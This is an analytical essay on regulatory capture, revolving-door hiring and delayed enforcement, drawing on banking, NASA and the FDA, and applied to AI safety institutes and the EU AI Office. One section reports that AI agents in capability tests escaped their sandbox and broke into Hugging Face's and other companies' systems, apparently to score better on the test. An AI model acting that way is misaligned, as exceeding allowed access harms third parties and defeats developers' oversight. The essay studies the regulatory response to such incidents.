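*Incentives and Ideology* (Kwak, 2014) describes an earlier incident. In 1998 Brooksley Born, then head of the same agency, proposed to consider regulating some derivatives. According to one of her aides, the deputy treasury secretary, Larry Summers, told her that thirteen bankers in his office said her proposal would cause the worst financial crisis since the Second World War. The bankers clearly had access to a senior official willing to pass on their message. But Summers already believed in light regulation, so they may not have needed to persuade him.

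None of these experiments involved regulators making decisions about banks. They make Kwak's three mechanisms plausible, but they can't show how much each one changed policy.

### Why cultural capture is hard to prove

Kwak concedes that it is rarely possible to show that cultural capture, and not something else, decided a policy. A regulator may agree with an industry because the industry is right, or because it had the better evidence at the time. The 2008 crash does not show that capture shaped the decisions that preceded it, since a reasonable decision can turn out badly.

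Timing is also a problem for the theory. People wanted approval long before the 1990s, so that desire alone cannot explain why regulation loosened then. Kwak answers that finance became more complex, new products outpaced the existing rules, lobbying grew, and bankers' pay rose far above officials'. These changes probably made regulators easier to influence, but most of them would also have helped banks persuade officials who did not identify with bankers.

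*Cultural Capture in Black and White* (Kwak, 2016) presents more direct evidence from an investigation of Goldman Sachs by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator. James Kidney, an SEC lawyer, wanted to pursue senior executives at the bank. The head of the SEC's team on complex mortgage securities disagreed, and in an email he described defendants in such cases as "good people who have done one bad thing". Kwak takes this as proof of sympathy with the whole class of defendants, but says he cannot judge whether the SEC would have won the broader case. The official may have sympathised with bankers and still been right that the evidence was too weak.

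Baxter, in *Understanding Regulatory Capture*, warns that people who lose a regulatory dispute often blame capture, even if the decision was correct. He also notes that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency has an implicit legal mandate to promote the banks it charters. When it helped Citibank against Smiley, it may have been doing what Congress created it to do. Baxter was an executive at the bank Wachovia for about a decade, so he knows the industry well, though by Kwak's reasoning he might also identify with it.

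### Separating influence from ideology

Kwak distinguishes a regulator's beliefs from the pressures that led her to adopt them. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve until 2006, repeatedly said that private parties restrained risk-taking better than governments did. He ran one of the most independent agencies in the country and was popular with the public, so he had little need to please the banks. Kwak concludes in *Incentives and Ideology* that reforms to an agency's funding or accountability do not deal well with a belief like Greenspan's, which has to be defeated by argument.

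The distinction helps in choosing remedies but is much less useful for explaining a particular decision. Kwak says social pressures make people more willing to adopt a belief that already has plausible arguments behind it. An official who picked up her views from bankers may therefore give the same reasons for the same decision as one who formed them at university.

Knowing when an official's views formed helps show whether social influence explains them. Presidents from Ronald Reagan onwards appointed people who had favoured deregulation long before they arrived in Washington, so meeting bankers while in office cannot have given them the idea. Social influence better explains the views of a career official that drifted over ten years of meetings with banks, but Kwak does not trace any individual official's views over time.

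One episode counts against status as an explanation. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan told the Federal Reserve's main conference that financial liberalisation was making the financial system less stable. He was one of the world's leading finance scholars, with as much academic prestige as anyone there, but senior figures criticised him and policy did not change. People may defer to prestige mainly when they like the message.

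### Patent examiners and their future employers

Regulators' careers are easier to study than their beliefs because careers leave records. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) uses these records to study the US Patent and Trademark Office, where many examiners leave to join law firms that file patent applications for inventors. The firms pay better, and supervisors at the office rarely look closely at even a junior examiner's decisions.

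Tabakovic and Wollmann linked just over a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and the law firms that filed them. Examiners granted 12.6–17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them than to other firms, a difference of 8.5–11.9 percentage points. The gap was still 8.5 points after adjusting for some examiners being more lenient and some firms filing better applications. The patent office assigns applications within each technical unit roughly at random, so examiners could not pick easy ones from firms they liked.

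An examiner might still favour a firm because she respects its work, then join it for the same reason. Three further results make a wish for a job more likely:

- Examiners who left for law firms were also lenient towards other firms in the same postal district as their future employer. They granted these firms about 5 percentage points more patents, although the firms never hired them.
- The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring and weaker in recessions. Respect for a firm's work has no obvious reason to follow the job market.
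- Examiners who later joined law firms granted more patents to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to find work. Examiners who stayed at the patent office did not, so fondness for a familiar city is a poor explanation.

The extra patents also seem to have been worse. Later patents cited them 21–27% less often, and citations are a common but rough measure of quality. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that they found no evidence of explicit deals. A tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same pattern, so even this study can't fully separate material interest from culture.

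### SEC lawyers who left for private practice

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, found something quite different. They followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. By 2011, 31% of the lawyers had left for private law firms. If these lawyers had been courting future employers, they should have been softer than their colleagues. If they had been showing off their skill, they should have been tougher.

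deHaan and colleagues measured toughness by the damages collected, whether prosecutors also brought criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive. Lawyers who left for any private firm won larger damages in cases that had damages, but did not differ on the other two measures. The results were clearer for lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Each extra case that a lawyer's new firm had defended in the sample was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive.

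But enforcement was weaker on some measures when the lawyers who later joined these specialist firms had worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or when they joined firms that already employed many former SEC staff. This may be because a lawyer's contacts matter more than her courtroom record in those cases.

The study also covers only what happens after the SEC files charges. An SEC lawyer who wanted to help a future employer could let an investigation lapse before then, and the SEC does not publish the names of companies it investigates but does not charge. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made this objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. His group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation.

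### How both findings can be true

deHaan and colleagues mainly compared SEC lawyers who left with those who stayed, while Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how each examiner treated a future employer and other firms. Suppose an SEC lawyer usually wins $10 million when her colleagues win $8 million, but wins only $9 million against the firm that later hires her. She is tougher than her colleagues but softer on her future employer than on other firms. The SEC study would have trouble detecting this because it has only about two cases per lawyer.

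The prospect of a law firm job also rewards different behaviour in SEC lawyers and patent examiners. A firm that defends companies wants someone who can build a strong case, and an SEC lawyer can prove that ability only by building strong cases. A patent examiner can please a firm by granting its applications, and hardly anyone will check those decisions. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) similarly argues that the revolving door's effects can vary between agencies.

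The effect of the revolving door may also depend on seniority. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) considered the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive and proposed a different risk. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's summary, they argue that the movement of SEC division heads may expose the agency to cultural biases. deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between trial lawyers who had come from private firms and those who had not, but a division head sets priorities for everyone in the division.

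AI companies employ people to find flaws in their models, so an evaluator at an AI safety institute who publishes an alarming discovery is advertising a skill they will pay for, much as the SEC lawyers did. When she reports privately to a company before release, her position is closer to the patent examiner's, because the company benefits at once if she calls a flaw minor and few outsiders will ever see her reasoning. The prospect of a job in industry could therefore make evaluators tougher in published reports but more lenient in confidential advice.

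### Who moves between AI companies and government

People have moved between AI companies, safety organisations and government institutes. In April 2024 the US Commerce Department announced Paul Christiano as head of AI safety at the institute that later became CAISI. He had worked at OpenAI, then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team became METR. Geoffrey Irving, who became chief scientist of Britain's AISI, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also came from OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, left in 2025 and then joined Anthropic.

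In 2026 Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, left less than a week after becoming CAISI's director. The White House removed him after realising where he had worked, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Trump administration. The dispute gave the White House a reason to object to Anthropic in particular, so the removal probably did not reflect a general policy on conflicts of interest.

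His successor, Chris Fall, had a background in universities and government science. He still had to deal with Anthropic's executives, because he was involved in talks about restoring access to two of the company's models after the Commerce Department put export controls on them in June. He resigned after three months, and the administration gave no reason.

These careers show that the conditions for cultural capture exist, but not that anyone's judgement has suffered. Repeating the patent study would be difficult because an institute that tests thirty models a year makes far too few decisions to compare. An institute could instead run a small experiment, attaching different company names to the same transcript of a model misbehaving and asking evaluators how serious the behaviour is. If former employees of a company rated the behaviour as less serious under that company's name, the institute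 would have direct evidence of bias.

### The companies' outlook and the safety community's

Regulators' staff who come from AI companies are likely to bring some of the companies' assumptions with them. One is that powerful AI will arrive whatever any single company does, so careful developers should stay at the front. Another is that enough testing and safeguards will usually make a model fit to release.

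Many other recruits come from the AI safety community, a loose network of researchers and non-profits who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. They tend to worry most about loss of control and about weapons. In Kwak's comparison, people who apply to work at the Environmental Protection Agency usually care about the environment already, which protects them from identifying with polluters, though critics accuse the agency of being too close to environmental groups. Similarly, an institute full of people who are worried about AI may be less likely to identify with AI companies but too close to the safety community. That closeness could lead staff to neglect other dangers, such as discrimination, although it would not be regulatory capture because the influence does not come from the industry.

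The protection is also weaker than at the environmental agency because the two groups overlap. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety concerns, and the large AI companies employ many people from the safety community. An evaluator who distrusts a company's sales department may still trust its safety team, who read the same papers and used to be her colleagues. Both groups also believe that the most capable models matter most and should be studied through technical evaluation, so staff from either could overlook a problem that appears only when tired nurses use an ordinary model.

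### Is there anyone else to hire?

The usual defence of hiring regulators from industry is that nobody else has the necessary knowledge. Few people have trained or tested a frontier model, and most of them learned to do it at a handful of companies. Baxter similarly argues that some closeness between regulators and banks is inevitable and even desirable, because regulators need to understand the business. deHaan and colleagues point out that if the revolving door were closed, the SEC would probably have to pay more or accept weaker recruits.

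Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites the view that agencies must turn to industry experts because they lack expertise in new technologies. He uses the risk of capture to argue against writing special laws for AI, and would rely mainly on general law and the courts. But a judge deciding whether a company built a chatbot negligently also needs expert witnesses, and many of them would come from the same industry.

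The reply is convincing for some jobs. Someone who has never worked with a frontier model would struggle to design a test that draws out its full abilities. But other jobs don't require having worked at an AI company. A statistician can tell whether a company ran enough trials, and a hospital safety specialist knows how staff behave when software is usually right. In July 2026, AISI's general security team was the first to notice that AISI's agents were misbehaving.

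## Why problems that staff have found do not lead to action

A regulator can find a danger, assess it correctly and still not act on it for months. By then its experts have done most of what they can. The remaining decision will leave someone worse off, and the people who have to make it can nearly always ask for a little more evidence first.

Bank supervision provides an unusually well-documented example. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, was the main federal supervisor of Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023. Seven weeks later, the Fed published an account of what its staff had known and when.

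### The Fed's file on Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets grew from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. For example, a ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year is worth about a fifth less once new bonds pay 4%. A bank can withstand such a loss if it holds its bonds until they mature, but not if depositors want their money back and it has to sell. About 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured, so its customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

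Fed examiners can respond to a weak bank in several steps. They issue formal findings of problems that the bank must fix, and can lower its ratings, which restricts its expansion. They can also negotiate a memorandum of understanding, which is a confidential agreement on what the bank will fix, or impose a public order. The review that the Federal Reserve (2023) published on 28 April describes how far examiners got through these steps.

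| Date | What the examiners did |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity, the bank's ability to pay depositors on demand |
| May 2022 | Issued three findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | Rated the bank's governance deficient and began work on a memorandum of understanding |
| November 2022 | Issued a finding on how the bank modelled interest-rate risk |
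| March 2023 | Had not yet delivered the memorandum or completed a planned downgrade for interest-rate risk |

The ratings lagged well behind the findings. A team for large banks took over supervision of the bank in February 2021 but issued its first ratings 18 months later, in August 2022. Until then, the bank kept the satisfactory ratings it had earned when it was much smaller. In those first ratings, the team still judged the bank's liquidity good enough, even though it had written six findings about it nine months earlier.

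On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion by selling bonds and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and asked for about $100 billion more on 10 March, when California's regulator closed the bank. The bank still had 31 open supervisory findings, roughly three times as many as similar banks.

### Consensus and the burden of proof

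Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led the review. One of its four main conclusions was that supervisors who identified weaknesses "did not take sufficient steps" to get the bank to fix them, according to the Federal Reserve's announcement. Barr's team called the supervisors' approach too deliberative and said examiners kept collecting evidence in an environment that required consensus.

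Requiring consensus can slow an office down even if nobody in it is especially hesitant. Suppose five officials must all agree to a downgrade, and each has an 80% chance of being ready to sign in any given month. All five will be ready together in only about a third of months (0.8⁵), so the downgrade will take three months on average. One official deciding alone would take about five weeks.

Staff also told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks, meet a higher standard of proof and show that they had treated banks fairly. No written policy required this. Staff had picked it up from meetings and from what happened to colleagues' proposals, and the pressure led them to delay some actions and drop others. Barr's team traced the pressure to a policy shift under earlier leaders. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, reported that the review also blamed rule changes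 in 2019 that exempted all but the biggest banks from strict scrutiny.

### Was the Fed right about its own failure?

Barr had some reason to blame the previous leadership, since he had succeeded Randal Quarles, who oversaw the 2019 changes. The evidence for a change of culture came largely from interviews with unnamed staff, who had an interest in explaining why they had not acted. Bank Reg Blog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* called the conclusions about supervisors' attitudes the most interesting in the review but also "the most nebulous". The dates of the findings and ratings are much firmer evidence because they come from the file.

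American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* blamed inflation and the Fed's own interest rate increases more than deregulation. Rising rates explain why the bonds lost value, but not why this bank collapsed when most banks facing the same rates did not, or why its supervisors took so long to act.

It is less clear that faster action would have saved the bank. The reviewers conceded that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" (Reg Report, *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023). By the end of September 2022, unrealised losses on the bonds the bank planned to hold to maturity were about as large as its equity. A memorandum signed that autumn could have made the bank plan better for withdrawals but not undone those losses. The better opportunity was in November 2021, when rates were still near zero and examiners had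 just written the six liquidity findings.

Michelle Bowman, who became vice chair for supervision in June 2025, concluded instead that examiners had paid too much attention to process and documentation and too little to serious financial risks. In November 2025 the Fed told examiners, in published principles, to reverse those priorities. Her argument has some force for Silicon Valley Bank, where the one finding on interest-rate modelling was easy to lose among thirty others. But examiners may need more proof if they must show that a problem is financially material before raising it, and the staff who dealt with the bank said the need for proof had held them back.

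Also in November 2025, the Fed changed its ratings so that a large bank can count as "well managed" with one deficient rating out of three. Silicon Valley Bank had exactly one in August 2022, so under the new rule it would still have counted as well managed seven months before it failed. The Fed also planned to cut the supervision staff at its Washington headquarters by about 30% by the end of 2026, which will make it harder to tell whether any later delay comes from the new rules or from the smaller staff.

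### What Vaughan found at NASA

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed two ideas that help explain how an organisation can tolerate a known problem. She studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because its rubber seals, called O-rings, had failed.

Engineers had known since 1981 that the seals in the space shuttle's boosters were being damaged. The design allowed for no damage, but they investigated, calculated that a seal could lose more rubber than this and still work, and accepted the risk. Further damage on later flights fell within what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this process normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Nobody had to break a rule or knowingly gamble with lives, because each decision was reasonable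 given the one before it. But the idea doesn't fit everyone involved. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the boosters, warned in July 1985 that the seals could cause a catastrophe.

Similarly, Silicon Valley Bank repeatedly exceeded its own limit on interest-rate risk from 2017 on, and nothing bad followed. In 2022 it changed an assumption in its model with little justification, which made the risk appear smaller.

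Vaughan's second idea, structural secrecy, is that dividing work among teams can keep warning signs apart even if nobody hides anything. One team knows about a part, another knows about the weather, and the summary that reaches senior managers leaves out both teams' doubts. The Fed's file has traces of this, with examiners' findings about nervous depositors in 2021 and about interest rates a year later recorded under separate headings with separate ratings. Neither weakness was sure to be fatal by itself, but together they meant that the bank would have to sell bonds at a loss just when its customers were most likely to panic.

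In an earlier study, *Autonomy, Interdependence, and Social Control* (1990), Vaughan asked why the bodies overseeing shuttle safety had missed the hazard. NASA's internal safety staff had access to the engineers but got their money and information from the organisation they were checking. Congress had created an outside panel after a fatal fire in 1967. This panel was more independent but had few members, a very broad remit and little contact with the details. A third body, a crew safety panel, had lapsed years before the disaster. Vaughan concluded that oversight was weakened both by the outside panel's independence, which kept it from seeing enough, and by the internal staff's dependence on NASA, which limited how far they could challenge the agency.

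A lack of staff also contributed. The presidential commission on the disaster found that, in the headquarters office responsible for safety, one person spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. The Fed's examiners were better placed than either group because they had legal access to the bank's records and did not rely on the bank for their budget. Vaughan's study therefore explains their failure to escalate less well than it explains NASA's failure to notice.

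### Who has to prove what

On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at the booster company advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature at the coldest previous launch. They could not say exactly how cold was too cold, and one launch at 75°F had also damaged the booster seals. NASA managers challenged their reasoning, and the company's managers withdrew the advice. One of the company's managers later testified that they had to prove the launch unsafe, when normally they had to prove a launch safe.

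The managers had demanded stronger evidence but had not asked anyone to look for it, although it was available. The engineers had mainly examined flights with damaged seals. The commission later compared all 24 flights for which it had data and found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the other 20. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300.

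*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes a similar argument about AI. A government that will not regulate until it has strong evidence of harm tends to neglect risks that are new or hard to measure. Companies hold much of the relevant information, and without regulation they may not have to collect or disclose it. The lack of evidence then becomes a reason not to pass the rules that would produce it. The paper points out that defenders of tobacco in the 1960s and of fossil fuels in the 1980s also tried to delay regulation by calling for more evidence. It recommends that governments make finding and studying AI risks their first regulatory objective, and lists 15 ways to do so.

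Tobacco and fossil fuels are somewhat convenient examples, because the warnings about both turned out to be right. AI has a small counterexample. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, fearing that people would use it to produce disinformation. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. A regulator that had banned GPT-2 would have found it harder to persuade anyone of the next danger.

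Suppose delaying a model costs €20 million and releasing a dangerous one would cause €2 billion of harm. Delay is worth its cost if the chance of danger is above 1%, so a regulator that waits until it is 95% sure will wait far too long. But a regulator that acts at 1% will be wrong about 99 times in 100, and companies will have to pay for every mistake. They are entitled to ask for its reasons, and a court may strike down the decision if those reasons are weak. In 2022, for example, the EU's General Court annulled a €1.06 billion competition fine that the European Commission had imposed on the chip maker Intel in 2009, because the Commission's analysis was incomplete.

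This is a good reason to demand strong evidence before imposing a ban or a fine, but not before asking questions. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) defends evidence-based policy and also calls on governments to help produce the evidence, for instance by requiring companies to disclose more and protecting outside researchers. The two camps therefore agree on much of what should happen first, but less on what to do if the evidence is still unclear afterwards.

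### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, an agent used an unknown flaw in supporting software to reach the open internet on 9 July. Agents then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, apparently to do better on the test. METR, which investigated the incident, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Hugging Face later reconstructed around 17,600 of their actions and found that its other customers' models and data were unaffected. It disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI established that its agents were probably responsible.

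Anthropic later checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had guessed credentials and accessed three companies' systems during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

American authorities had no general federal AI law to enforce. A bipartisan draft had drawn opposition from both parties, and Congress left for its August recess without introducing it, according to AI Central's *Passing The Buck*. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack in early September. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating several AI companies. Axios reported, however, that this inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its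 role in the attack. The EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that some American states were also investigating.

### What the EU AI Office did

The AI Office could not compel OpenAI to answer questions when the attack happened, because its powers began only on 2 August. Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, dates the first requests for information to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The Office sent one set, on safety and security, to leading developers and another to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Such a request must state its legal basis and set a deadline, and a company that gives incorrect or misleading information risks a fine.

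The Commission named no recipients until 9 October, when Virkkunen told a German news agency that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). The same day, she convened the office's scientific panel to discuss the summer's incidents, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

Press reports disagree about when the office first asked about the attack itself. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report of 14 October, links the early requests to the attacks and says the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that those requests had instead asked what safeguards the companies had, how they used outside experts to test their models, and how they monitored models after release. Specific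 questions about the incidents went to OpenAI and Anthropic only on 6 November (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). If she is right, the office first asked about the attack 16 weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

In November, the office asked how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. According to Uuk, it also asked how the companies had since changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reported that the replies arrived on 24 November. In early December, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had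 sent requests and was assessing the answers. The Commission had not announced any breach of the law or imposed any fine.

### Criticism in the European Parliament

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, accused the Commission of failing to keep pace with AI. He considered its working methods unsuited to such fast changes and its enforcement "not on the level" he wanted, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Voss is an ally of the Commission's president and belongs to the same party, which makes his criticism harder to dismiss as party politics.

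Four other members blamed the law as well. They included Brando Benifei, who had been a lead negotiator on the AI Act, and they argued that current rules do not cover research, testing and development. They also objected that the EU had shelved a plan to make AI companies easier to sue. Benifei thought the Act had correctly anticipated agents that escape control, but said the office needed political backing, independence and more technical staff, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

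The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that the rules were "fully fit for purpose" and had already forced companies to hand over information, but he gave no details. Virkkunen defended the order of the steps, telling the reporters in Lisbon that the first actions are always requests for information and that investigations can follow. The November questions also had a practical purpose. She said companies had reported incidents to the office, but it lacked an overall picture, had learned of some cases from the press, and had found that companies did not always know what their own agents were doing.

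That is close to structural secrecy. Each company reports its own incident, which can look like an isolated fault in one test. Somebody has to compare the reports to see how often agents escape and whether they do it in similar ways. The office was right to ask for this, but could have asked sooner.

### Law, staff or habit?

The law explains the office's inaction in the first two and a half weeks after the disclosure, when it had no power to demand answers. The law may also explain some of the later caution. Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers these attacks, because it exempts testing before release. The Commission holds that the Act applies once a model escapes its test and affects the EU market. Article 55 partly supports this, because it requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks that arise from development. OpenAI or Anthropic could still challenge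 the Commission in court, and an early defeat would weaken the office in later cases.

Doubt about whether the Act applies is a good reason to prepare a fine carefully, but a weaker reason to delay questioning the companies. Whether it applies depends partly on whether an incident affected Europe, and the office needed the companies' answers to find that out.

The safety unit's small size probably slowed the analysis of the first replies, which may have run to thousands of pages. Its size is a less convincing explanation for the date of the second request, since a few officials could draft questions about a well-publicised attack in a week or two. They may have waited for the scientific panel, or for the first replies so as not to ask for the same material twice. They may also have waited for political reasons, as the companies are American and President Trump has accused the EU of targeting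 American technology firms.

Habit is another possible explanation. The AI Office is new, but it belongs to the Commission, which tends to begin by requesting information when it enforces its other technology laws. In its case against X, formerly Twitter, under its law on online platforms, the Commission requested information in October 2023, opened formal proceedings two months later, and imposed a fine in December 2025. A finding about a platform's design may still be useful after two years because platforms change fairly slowly, but an AI developer could replace the model in question several times before the Commission reached a decision.

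Four months of enforcement is too short a time to establish a habit, and the office sent its first requests quickly for a body using new powers. Its response to the November replies will be better evidence of how it works. The open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarised calls on the Commission to use every step available to it, from its own evaluations to fines and removal from the market. If the replies leave the main questions unanswered and the office sends a third list instead of testing the models itself, it will be doing what the Fed's examiners did with Silicon Valley Bank, collecting more evidence when it already has enough to act on.

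## How blame and political pressure distort expert decisions

An official who asks for more evidence rarely gets into trouble, even if the delay harms the public, but one who approves something that later kills people may lose her career. Experts can therefore estimate a danger correctly and still make the wrong decision, because the consequences for them differ from the consequences for everyone else. Politicians can make the consequences for officials more or less severe.

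### A simple model of blame

Suppose an official must either release or block an AI system that is dangerous with probability p. Releasing a dangerous system does society harm H, and blocking a safe one deprives it of benefits B. The expected loss is pH from release and (1 − p)B from blocking. Blocking is therefore better for society when pH > (1 − p)B, or equivalently when p > B/(B + H).

The official bears only part of these losses. If her share of H is a and her share of B is b, she compares apH with b(1 − p)B, and blocks when p > bB/(bB + aH). The table shows the results for B = 1 and H = 9.

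| Who decides | a | b | Blocks when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who weighs society's full costs | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| An official who pays mainly for delay | 0.1 | 1 | about 53% |
| An official who pays mainly for accidents | 1 | 0.1 | about 1% |

Suppose an expert correctly estimates a 20% chance that an AI system is dangerous. The expected harm to society is 1.8 units if she releases it and 0.8 if she blocks it, so she should block it. But if she is blamed mainly for delay, her own expected penalty is only 0.18 for releasing it and 0.8 for blocking it, so she releases it. An official blamed mainly for accidents would rightly block this system, but would also block one with a 5% chance of danger, even though blocking that one does about twice as much expected harm to society as releasing it.

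Better science would not correct either official's decisions, because their estimates are already right. Heavier penalties would not necessarily help, because an official's threshold depends only on the ratio of a to b. An official who bears a tenth of each loss uses the same 10% threshold as society.

The model leaves out professional duty, which leads many officials to do what they think is right regardless of the consequences for themselves. It also assumes that officials choose once between allowing a release and blocking it, so only their average estimate of p matters. But officials are often unsure about p and can run another test or allow a limited release, so waiting to learn more may be worthwhile. Blame also depends on conduct, since officials who followed the procedure usually get less of it. And people disagree about H and B, so a critic who calls a regulator too cautious may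 just give accidents less weight than the regulator does.

### Drug approval and the fear of a visible mistake

The FDA's approval of medicines is the usual example of excessive caution. *Drug Kingpin*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that if the FDA approves a harmful drug, the press and patient groups attack the agency and Congress investigates. Patients who die waiting for a good drug seldom know that it would have saved them.

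Henry Miller, a former FDA official, led the team that reviewed genetically engineered insulin in the early 1980s. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. According to *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, his supervisor accepted the evidence but refused to sign, saying "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly" if anything went wrong. This is Miller's recollection, and even if the supervisor did fear blame, the FDA still approved the insulin about five months after receiving the application.

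In *Reputation and Power*, a draft introduction to his history of the FDA, Carpenter (2007) argues that the agency's power comes largely from its reputation for protecting patients and for scientific accuracy. A bad approval damages that reputation, so the agency has a reason to be cautious even if nobody in it fears for their job. Carpenter does not conclude that the FDA is too cautious, and according to *Regulating by Repute*, a review of the finished book, he thinks it regulated drugs well for decades.

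Judging whether the FDA is too cautious requires estimating the harm from both approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. Clinical trials for new drugs conventionally allow a 2.5% chance that a drug with no benefit will pass. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what that chance should be for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States, using data on the harm each disease does to find the trial design that would minimise the expected harm to patients.

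For pancreatic cancer, the best limit on the chance of approving an ineffective drug was between 23.9% and 27.8%, because patients who have no other treatment lose little by trying a drug that does not work. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best limit was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the usual standard was too lax. In a working paper with the same title, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) estimated the best limit at 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure. They called it "uninformed and vacuous" to criticise regulators as too cautious or too aggressive without considering how severe the disease is.

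Fear of blame does not explain this pattern well, because it should make the FDA too strict for every disease, and Montazerhodjat and Lo calculate that it is too lenient for some. Using one threshold for very different diseases looks more like an institutional habit, and they say that the conventional thresholds came to medicine from manufacturing. But their results depend on how much harm they assigned to approving an ineffective drug and to rejecting an effective one. They also do not account for companies testing weaker drugs if the standard fell. Under their proposal, a drug that does nothing would have about a one in four chance of passing a pancreatic cancer trial, which might attract many such drugs.

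Some of the FDA's delay also had a simpler cause, a shortage of staff. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 staff the agency added. In other work, Carpenter found that reviews were faster for diseases that got more media coverage and had richer patient organisations. FDA officials therefore seem to face consequences for delay when someone influential notices it. That is a poor way to set priorities, because the wealth of a patient organisation doesn't affect how deadly the disease is.

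### Deadlines and drugs already on sale

A 1992 law has also put the FDA under pressure to approve drugs quickly. Drug companies pay fees towards the cost of reviews, and the agency aims to decide within a set time. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that between 1993 and 2004 a drug was 3.4 times as likely to win approval in the two months before its deadline as at other times. Carpenter said that missing a deadline mainly hurts the agency's reputation, because investors and patient groups criticise it, so in the model a deadline raises b.

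Drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline also seemed to be less safe. Carpenter published corrected figures after the agency found mistakes in the data, and KFF Health News reported them in *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. About 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. That is roughly 13 drugs against 11, so reclassifying a few could noticeably change the result. Difficult applications may also take longer and so be more likely to reach the deadline, although the team checked several signs of unusual risk and found no difference.

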